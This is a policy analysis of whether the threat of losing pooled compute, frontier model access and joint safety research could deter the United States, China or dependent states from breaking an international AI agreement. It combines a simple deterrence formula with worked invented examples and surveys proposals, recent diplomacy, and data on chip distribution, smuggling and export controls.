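# Could the threat of losing shared AI benefits deter the United States or China from breaking an AI agreement?

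## The shared benefits on offer and the states that would receive them

Several researchers have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) in which governments accept limits on how they develop AI and in return receive a share of its benefits. In a simple version, members let inspectors into their largest data centres and train no model above a certain size without approval. In exchange, they draw on a shared stock of computing power, use the best models that any member has built, and work together on keeping such models under control. If a member secretly trained a larger model and the others found out, they could cut it off from these benefits. The question is whether the prospect of that loss would deter a member from breaking the agreement.

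The threat of losing shared AI benefits would deter some members more than others. A state that supplied most of the shared resources can take much of them with it if it leaves, so it has less to lose than a state that contributed nothing and would lose access to them all.

*Shared benefits* are goods that members receive because they are members. Pooled compute, frontier model access and joint safety research recur in the proposals. Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and members pool it by owning it together or opening it to one another. Frontier model access means the use of the most capable current models. A member might get an account on the developer's servers, through a programming interface (an API), or a copy of the model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone with enough chips can run. Joint safety research is shared work on testing models for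 dangerous abilities and making them behave as their developers intend.

Some of these benefits are much easier to withdraw than others. A provider can close an account in an afternoon, but nobody can take back model weights that a government has already copied or a research result that its scientists have already read.

*Defection* means breaking the agreement. A state can defect secretly, while still collecting the benefits, or openly, by leaving. *Exclusion* means that the other members cut a state off from the shared benefits because it defected.

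A *leading state* can build frontier AI from resources it controls. The United States is the clearest case because it has more AI compute than any other country and its companies build the strongest models. China is currently the *close rival*, behind the leader but able to compete without outside help. A *dependent state* relies on others for advanced chips or frontier models. Nearly every other country is in this group, including rich ones.

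These labels slightly oversimplify. O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. Each is a *chokepoint*, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The United States therefore needs its allies' cooperation to keep its lead, and the Netherlands, which depends on foreigners for frontier models, supplies machines that everybody else needs.

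### What governments could share, and why they would

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the benefits that could be shared into AI resources, access to AI systems, and money. Resources include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Access ranges from finished applications and APIs to models that anyone may download. Money could come from AI companies' profits or from tax revenue generated by AI-driven growth. Pooled compute is a resource, and so is most joint safety research, because it consists largely of people and know-how.

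In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples of how the benefits of AI could be shared. Governments could build a shared stock of computing power, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly fund its particle accelerators. Companies could charge less in poorer countries. A fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

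People who call for sharing AI's benefits have different aims. Some want faster growth in poor countries, and some want those countries to have their own AI instead of relying on foreign systems. Others have geopolitical aims, which a government can pursue by tying access to compliance with safety rules and threatening to exclude states that break them. The mix of motives affects how believable that threat is. A ministry that pays for data centres abroad to relieve poverty will be reluctant to switch them off when the host breaks a rule about AI.

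Dennis and colleagues also list obstacles, two of which bear directly on deterrence. First, sharing may be redundant because AI spreads through markets anyway. Clare and colleagues mention hundreds of millions of downloads of open-source models in more than 150 countries. Exclusion cannot take away what a state could obtain without the agreement, its *outside option*. Second, sharing may turn into coercion if recipients come to depend on a supplier who can then dictate to them. A state that wants technological self-determination will count this as a harm, while a state with geopolitical aims may count it as a success. An agreement designed so that exclusion hurts relies on the dependence that many recipients hope to escape, and recipients who see this have a reason to start building substitutes as soon as they join.

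One geopolitical aim of sharing AI benefits concerns rivals more than clients. Clare and colleagues suggest that sharing could make a race less intense by reducing the harm of losing. A government that expects a portion of the winner's gains has less reason to rush. This may well be the more relevant mechanism for China, but it works only if Chinese leaders believe that American leaders would share the gains after winning.

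### Whom the main proposals would attract

Four proposals spell out who would get what. In none of them does access to shared AI bring in the United States or China.

O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, draws loosely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not undercut them. The benefits would go especially to members in the Global South, which could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for their people, and cash. States that stand to gain most from AI by default would have to contribute. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier hardware and software.

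Expulsion would be a severe penalty for a dependent state. It would be an odd one for the United States, since it would release the country from its duty to pay. The United States would still have to worry about losing chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but those are its allies' exports and have little to do with the benefits programme. O'Keefe also warns that under a badly designed scheme, a recipient state could defect and keep the compute and model weights it had already received.

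The essay leaves open whether only democracies may join, so it does not settle whether China could be a member. It concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined. If China built such an industry, its case for membership would be stronger, but the threat of expulsion would lose its force against it.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a scheme that offers states access to trade rather than gifts. An International AI Organization, modelled partly on bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual firms. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. In *Proposing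 an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the organisation and that their trade policies would then push other states to join. They exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, where governments might be most tempted to cheat.

Unlike the loss of a gift, an import ban hurts a state in proportion to what it sells abroad, so even a state that needs nobody else's AI has something to lose. Without certification, the United States could keep building frontier models but lose foreign customers for the products that contain them. This assumes that other governments would dare to impose the ban.

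*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes the closest thing to a literal pool of shared benefits, a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies would build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The candidates include Britain, EU and NATO members such as France and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The argument starts from Belfield's estimate that, if trends continue, the cluster behind a leading model will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than almost any company can risk and a heavy burden even for a large state. Allies would contribute money, chip plants, talent and energy. In return, they could use the resulting models, either through the partnership's own API or through licensed bodies in each country that would hold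 the weights under supervision.

The United States would hold most of the power in this partnership. The clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the American government would most likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's tier reflects how much it paid and how early it gets access. An American administration could exclude an ally by closing its accounts. The allies could not exclude the United States in the same way, but they could withdraw their own money, engineers and chips. Belfield thinks the possibility of a rival project without the United States might give them some leverage, but doubts that East Asian governments, which rely on American military protection, would go through with it.

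The partnership would exclude China. Belfield calls a joint project between the two powers "neither feasible nor desirable", chiefly because of the risk of espionage and theft, and instead favors agreements that would let an adversary check what the partnership was doing. Such checks might reassure Chinese leaders, but losing them would not punish China for racing, since under the same plan the allies would keep restricting its access to advanced chips whatever it did.

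*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would need the United States and China as parties to be effective, but the provisions it lists offer neither country any shared benefit. The treaty would set a threshold of training compute. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, would audit each model above the threshold, and governments would have to halt development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

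Earlier, in their review of incentives, Scholefield and colleagues present the distribution of AI resources and technologies as a way to draw in states "not at the forefront" of development. For leading states, they cite only a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing might appeal to governments who want a larger share of the world market. That is a reason for a state to share AI, but a state that shares to win customers can keep doing so outside any treaty. Scholefield and colleagues still rate benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives, ahead of joint research and development.

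Their review also describes a more drastic idea, a joint international laboratory that alone could build the most powerful models. Tolga Bilge would let only this laboratory train models with more than 10²³ operations, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the limit at 10²⁴. Both limits are far below the 2 × 10²⁵ or so operations that, by Belfield's figures, went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so either laboratory would take over work that companies have been doing for years. If governments obeyed such a rule, every member, including the United States, would depend on the laboratory for its best models, and a leading state that was excluded would lose something it had stopped making for itself. But it would still have its engineers and chip designs, and could start building models again. Scholefield and colleagues do not adopt the idea, and their treaty would not exempt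 any international laboratory from its rules.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have no arrangement in force to pool compute, models or safety research. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next meeting was due by November. The governments also agreed on a communication channel for serious incidents, although Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. The channel is useful, but a state that lost it would lose no compute or models. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so joint safety research between the two countries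 has no White House support.

Each power also has its own grouping. The American one is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. In November its members issued the San Francisco Declaration, which promises closer coordination on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists nine signatories besides the United States, namely Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

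Chinese officials object to the whole approach. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, relays the Foreign Ministry's view that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. The article also quotes a January analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which described the original Pax Silica text as a statement of principles with no mechanism yet to implement it. The newspaper has reason to belittle the pact, but the November declaration has not changed much on this point, because working groups fall far short of a common stock of chips that members could lose.

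Twenty-nine countries became founding members of China's counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, by signing the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state news agency names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua lists broad aims: international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims include no pool of compute or models, and no penalty for a member that misbehaves.

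Both sides are therefore courting dependent states. As early as 2024, O'Keefe expected that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. Many middle powers have responded by joining initiatives from both sides, according to a September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Science and Technology Daily cites. If either grouping ever ties access to chips or models to membership, a state expelled from one may be welcome in the other.

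## When the threat of exclusion outweighs the gain from defecting

If one grouping expelled a country and the other welcomed it, the country might lose little, even if the first grouping's benefits were generous. Whether the threat of exclusion deters a country also depends on how quickly the country could find substitutes, how likely the other members are to detect a violation and act on it, and how much the country would gain by defecting. A short formula combines these factors.

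### Adding up the loss

Let b be the value a state gets from membership each year, minus what it contributes and what it would have without the agreement. For example, if a country draws computing time worth 12 units a year from the pool, contributes 3, and would have 5 without the agreement, its b is 4.

An excluded state would lose b a year at first, but the loss would shrink as the state bought from another supplier, copied, or built its own. The erosion rate μ is the yearly rate at which the loss shrinks. The loss halves in about eight months if μ = 1 and in nearly three years if μ = 0.25. Governments also care less about later losses, and the discount rate r measures how much less. Valued on the day the state defects, its yearly loss t years later is therefore b·exp(−(r+μ)t).

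The loss does not begin on that day. A secret defector keeps its benefits until the other members find out and cut it off, which takes w years. Assume that it starts work on substitutes straight away, as a government planning to cheat probably would. Adding up the losses from year w onwards gives

∫ b·exp(−(r+μ)t) dt, from t = w to ∞, = b·exp(−(r+μ)w) / (r+μ)

That is the cost of an exclusion that certainly happens and never ends. In practice the others detect the defection only with probability p, and once they have detected it they carry out the exclusion only with probability q. If D is the gain from defecting, expressed as a single sum in the same units, permanent exclusion deters the state when

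p·q·b·exp(−(r+μ)w) / (r+μ) > D

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) state the general principle that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain from the violation. The punishment need not be fair or match the harm done to others.

### Three imaginary states

The numbers in this example are invented. All three states have a discount rate of 5 percent (r = 0.05), keep their benefits for half a year after defecting (w = 0.5), and face an 80 percent chance of detection (p = 0.8).

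| | b | μ | q | Expected loss | b needed if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent state | 10 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| Close rival | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Leading state | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 105 |

The dependent state and the close rival receive the same yearly benefit, but the dependent state stands to lose almost eight times as much. It would take longer to replace what it lost, which accounts for a factor of about five, and the other members are more likely to exclude it, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. If defecting were worth 5 to each state, the threat would deter the dependent state but not the rival. To deter the leading state by adding benefits alone, the other members would have to raise the benefits to more than fifty times their current level.

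Members might prefer to suspend a violator for a fixed time rather than exclude it permanently. A suspension of s years imposes only a fraction, 1 − exp(−(r+μ)s), of the penalty from permanent exclusion. A one-year suspension would reduce the dependent state's expected loss from 20.7 to 5.4, barely more than it gains by defecting. The rival's expected loss would fall proportionally less, from 2.7 to 1.8, because it would have replaced much of what it lost within the year anyway. Short suspensions therefore weaken the threat most against the states that permanent exclusion could deter.

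Downs and colleagues found a similar link between the length of a punishment and what it can enforce. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and discount the future at 5 percent. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as cuts deepen.

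They suspect that governments respond by avoiding treaties that would need heavy punishment. Their examples include SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent and closely matched what both sides already planned. An AI agreement could likewise set limits above anything its members meant to build. The gain from defecting, D, would then be close to zero, and members' compliance would not be evidence that the threat of exclusion deters anyone.

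### Which terms matter most

The close rival's expected loss of 2.7 is near enough to the 5 it would gain that different terms could make the loss exceed the gain. Changing one term at a time gives these results.

| Change for the close rival | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No discounting (r from 0.05 to 0) | 2.9 |
| Certain detection (p from 0.8 to 1) | 3.4 |
| Certain exclusion (q from 0.6 to 1) | 4.5 |
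| Immediate cut-off (w from 0.5 to 0) | 4.6 |
| Twice the benefits (b from 10 to 20) | 5.4 |
| Substitutes at half the speed (μ from 1 to 0.5) | 6.6 |

Only the last two changes are enough by themselves. Slowing the substitutes does more than doubling the benefits because it preserves the loss both during the half-year before the cut-off and in every year after it. A benefit that grows more valuable each year has the same effect as slower erosion. If b grew at a yearly rate of 0.5, as the value of access to fast-improving models might, the rival's expected loss would again be 6.6, although fast progress would probably raise D too.

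Better inspections would not be enough to deter this rival, because it would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught. The dependent state, by contrast, would comply if it faced a one-in-five chance of detection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to catch violations, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and ordinary espionage. They judged that states could probably get round the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress on them. A value of 0.8 for p is therefore optimistic for a state determined to hide what it is doing.

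Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also finds that detection need not be close to certain to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, two countries agree to pause frontier AI, and each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and resumes the race. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. The punishment in this model is a renewed race, which can hurt even a country that needs nobody else's chips. Exclusion from shared benefits would not have the same effect on such a country.

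A fixed w also seems too simple in Gan's model, because compute keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. A follower that is six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up if it started then, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. By that point, a cut-off that took six months would come too late to stop it.

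### Dependence after adjustment

Social scientists studied how substitutes affect power long before anyone proposed sharing AI. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1945) examined how Germany had used trade to gain influence over smaller countries. He argued that this power comes from being able to stop the trade, and that its strength depends on how much the other country gains from trading and how long and painful it would be for that country to adjust to doing without it.

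The dependence is often very unequal. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only a percent or two of Germany's imports. If trade stopped, German firms could find other suppliers far more easily than Bulgarian farmers could find other customers. A country that wants influence therefore has a reason to trade with small partners, even when larger ones offer better terms.

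In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call a country *sensitive* if an outside change harms it before it has altered its policies, and *vulnerable* if the harm continues after it has. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a jump in its price, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable.

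Measuring b immediately after the cut-off would capture sensitivity and so exaggerate the threat. Suppose a government's ministries all use a foreign AI model and the supplier closes their accounts. The disruption might be severe, but most of it would not recur year after year if the ministries could move within a week to an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. So b should include only the value that such easy switches can't replace. Slower switches, such as building a data centre or a chip industry, belong in μ.

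A state can also prepare for exclusion before it defects. If it spent five years as a member building substitutes for the shared benefits, it would lose less than on the day it joined. Members who rely on the threat would need to keep measuring b and μ, since the values at signing could soon be out of date.

### Joining and complying

The environmental economist Barrett (2000) points out that a state can refuse to join a treaty, or join and then refuse to comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may not be credible.

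Shared benefits give a state more reason to join an agreement than to comply with it. A state that stays outside goes without the benefits from the first day, without anyone having to detect a violation or vote for a penalty. Its loss is b/(r+μ), which is 9.5 for the close rival. If the rival joined and later left openly, the other members would be certain to detect it and could cut off the benefits immediately, but they might not do so, so its expected loss would be 5.7. If it cheated secretly, its expected loss would be 2.7. If D were 5 in all three cases, this rival would join and would not leave openly, but it would cheat secretly.

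D would probably be lower for an open departure than for a secret one, because the other members would react sooner. This gives more reason to worry about secret defection.

Trade limits and the offer of benefits helped persuade a reluctant India to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to produce and use more of the chemicals and at first stayed out. It signed in 1992, when the bar on trade with members was shrinking its potential market and members were offering to help pay for the phase-out. The episode is weaker evidence about compliance among the founding members. Downs and colleagues note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, so many members had little to gain by cheating.

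The formula for joining leaves out the other members' restraint, which might matter more to a leading state than any shared benefit. In Gan's example, that restraint makes the agreement worth having. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. The monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating, but its cost must be low enough that both countries still want to join. The intensity needed rises as the time available to respond shrinks, and in the example no level meets both requirements after month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

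Patience can make a deal easier to keep but also harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models states that first bargain over a deal and then repeatedly decide whether to keep it. States that care more about the future are more likely to keep a deal because they have more to lose from its collapse, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms because they will live with those terms for longer. A government with a low r might therefore spend years arguing about its share of a compute pool and still be a reliable member once it joins.

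### Leaders, lobbies, status and very large prizes

The formula treats a state as a single decision-maker with a long horizon. A leader who counted only the benefits that arrived while in office, and expected to stay for four more years on average, would in effect discount future benefits at a rate of about 0.30 instead of 0.05. This would reduce the dependent state's expected loss from 20.7 to 9.9. At a rate of about 0.66, which nearly halves the value of a benefit one year away, the threat would no longer outweigh a D of 5. Impatience would also shrink D if the gains from racing took years to arrive.

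Domestic groups complicate b. Hirschman observed that exporters who depend on trade with a powerful country will press their own government to stay on good terms with it. Hospitals and firms that had built their work around a shared AI model might do the same. But a domestic AI company could profit from an exclusion that removed its foreign competitors, and might lobby for defection even if the country as a whole lost by it. Governments have broken shared trade rules to satisfy protectionists at home. The examples Downs and colleagues list include European payments to oilseed producers, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese limits on beef and citrus.

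Some governments might value membership partly for the status it brings, which other suppliers cannot easily replace. Suppose that 2 of the close rival's 10 units were status, which eroded at 0.25 a year while the rest eroded at 1. Its expected loss would rise from 2.7 to 4.9, because the 2 longer-lasting units would contribute more to the loss than the other 8. Status could also work against the agreement if a government won admiration at home by defying it.

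D may also be far larger than any yearly benefit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building verification into AI chips, suggests judging an agreement by how much defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning the AI race. If winning were worth 10,000 on the invented scale used above, and defecting first raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, D would be 100, nearly five times what the dependent state stands to lose.

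*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models such a race between teams that choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. In the main example, the teams share an income of 4 per round and compete for a final prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. Teams that skip the precautions save money and move faster, but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all teams took precautions, yet skipping them becomes the norm.

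In this model, teams that start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move do not improve the outcome. The outcome also does not improve when careless teams have a chance of being caught in each round and losing everything they earned in it, a penalty close to exclusion from a yearly benefit.

Slowing the careless teams does help, even when the teams that impose the penalty lose as much speed as they take away. The model describes many teams that imitate whoever is doing well, so it fits two rival governments only loosely. But it suggests that when the prize is very large, exclusion would deter a defector only if it slowed the defector's AI development, which losing chips might do but losing a subsidy would not.

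## What pooled computing power is worth to the United States, China and others

Losing shared chips would slow a state's AI development only if they made up a large part of the chips it used. The United States has so many chips of its own that the rest of the world could add little. China has far fewer and makes new ones slowly, so it could gain much more from a pool. But when the US government offered to sell China American chips in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government held back the purchases.

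### Where the chips are

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that based them on customs records. The records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A Taiwanese news report on the estimates, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that China has about 18 percent of the chips but relies on less powerful ones. The United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead is growing.

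These shares count chips by location, whoever owns them. If Microsoft put chips in a Swedish data centre, they would count towards Sweden. Other estimates count chips by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The total American share is higher because it includes other owners, such as xAI.

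AI chips can be owned in one country, located in another and used by a company from a third. For example, a Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

Exclusion depends partly on where the chips are and who owns them. A government can most easily switch off chips on its own territory, but Washington can also give orders to American companies about their data centres abroad.

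### What a pool would add

The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, China has 10 percent and all other countries together have 18 percent. If those other countries gave all their chips to the United States, its compute would rise by 25 percent (18/72).

That is a little over two months of growth. World capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If a state's compute grows by a factor g each year, multiplying it by k is worth

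12 · ln(k) / ln(g) months of growth.

Growth may have slowed since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the table shows both rates.

| Gain from the pool | Months of growth at 3.3 times a year | At 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The United States adds all compute outside both countries (k = 1.25) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| China doubles its compute (k = 2) | 7.0 | 9.1 |
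| A small holder triples its compute (k = 3) | 11.0 | 14.4 |

The American figure is an upper limit because other governments would keep most of their chips for their own companies and ministries. If they lent the United States a quarter of them, its computing power would rise by about 6 percent, equal to less than three weeks of growth. Some of the 18 units already belong to American companies. The United States would also have to contribute computing power, and if it put in more than it took out, its b from compute would be negative.

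Pooling also would not create new chips, at least in the short run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says chip production limits how fast anyone can build up AI compute (CNAS 2026). An extra chip for one member therefore usually means one fewer for another buyer. Members could still gain by lending each other idle capacity, or by paying together for a cluster that none could afford alone. A shared cluster is worth less to a country whose companies already build the largest clusters in the world.

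An American administration that wanted more compute for a frontier project could first redirect compute already in the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's supply goes to other users. If the leading American labs used half of their country's compute, giving them the other half would double their supply, compared with the 25 percent gain from adding all the compute in the rest of the world.

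The United States could soon replace the compute it shared, however. It could triple the compute of a country with 0.5 of the 100 units by giving it one unit, which would take about four days to replace at the faster growth rate. Doubling China's compute would take 10 units, or about a month and a half of growth. But that transfer would also reduce the United States from 7.2 times China's compute to 3.1 times, and many American officials would object far more to the smaller advantage than to the lost growth.

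The calculation in months assumes that a state's own compute would otherwise have grown as fast as the world's, which probably understates the value of a pool to China. If Chinese compute only doubled each year, another doubling would be worth 12 months, and if it grew by half each year, about 20 months. The calculation also treats all compute as equally useful. A chip in a shared data centre that foreign inspectors can visit is worth less to a government than one in its own data centre, especially for military work.

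### What China could get without a pool

Epoch AI estimates in a report on Huawei that the company, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while the American company Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would have the same computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

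Epoch estimates that China had computing power equivalent to roughly 2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than two years to produce that much, while Nvidia needs about a month.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The company stockpiled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, as a state would if it expected to be cut off. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

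Huawei's output would still grow in this case. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5 times a year, 1 percent of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, some 60 percent more than Huawei makes now. But Huawei would be growing by less than 30 percent a year, far below the world rate.

Forecasts of Chinese chip production are uncertain, and Huawei might find more memory than Epoch expects. But even if in 2028 it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied, Epoch estimates that its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still puts the share at 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei does better on cost, as Epoch estimates that its newest chip may match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth per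 dollar. For running some models, memory bandwidth matters more than raw computing speed.

Smuggling has been a second large source of computing power for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, and the other on the number of sellers on China's grey market and the volumes they handle. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling has gone undetected.

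Chip smuggling to China continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses public trade statistics to estimate that it was worth at least 11 billion dollars that year. The paper also cites a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The United States can therefore partly cut off smuggled chips as an alternative to pooled computing power, but the chips already in China will keep working, and nobody is likely to recover them.

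Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, and Epoch's smuggling figures don't include these rentals. In early November 2026, Moonshot, a leading Chinese model developer, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). American law did not at the time stop such companies from selling computing time to Chinese customers.

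On 19 November, a rule took effect that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round its limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more compute than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule applies worldwide, including when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

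Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These estimates are rough, since a company might exaggerate the damage to win government support, and Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had made their models harder to copy. Still, if losing rented chips would halve a developer's pace, the developer depends heavily on them.

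This suggests that China would find compute hard to replace. In the invented example, if the close rival found substitutes for pooled compute as slowly as the dependent state does (μ = 0.25), its expected loss would rise from 2.7 to 13.8, well above the 5 it would gain by defecting. The threat of losing a large enough share of a compute pool might therefore deter China. But the United States now withholds most of this compute regardless of what China does about AI safety. The threat of withdrawal could add any deterrence only after the United States had granted access and China had come to rely on it.

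### Why Beijing held back American chips

China has twice had the chance to accept more American chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence, which cut off the supply. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

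The second offer was better than the first. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever cleared for China, according to CFR. It did so partly because it was concerned that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. In May 2026 American officials approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the firms waited for clearance from Chinese regulators, according to the trade publication Forkast.

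One explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei's sales. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that China is likely to create artificial demand for its own chips, so American sales would do little to slow its chip companies. Huawei has indeed forecast that its AI chip revenue would rise from 7.5 billion dollars in 2025 to 12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

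Another explanation is that Chinese leaders feared a second cut-off. Chinese companies had built systems around the H20 when Washington stopped the supply with little warning. This motive is hard to distinguish from protectionism, because a government that fears a cut-off will also want a strong domestic chip industry. Either way, Beijing gives up compute now to replace American chips sooner. In the formula's terms, it accepts a smaller b in exchange for a larger μ.

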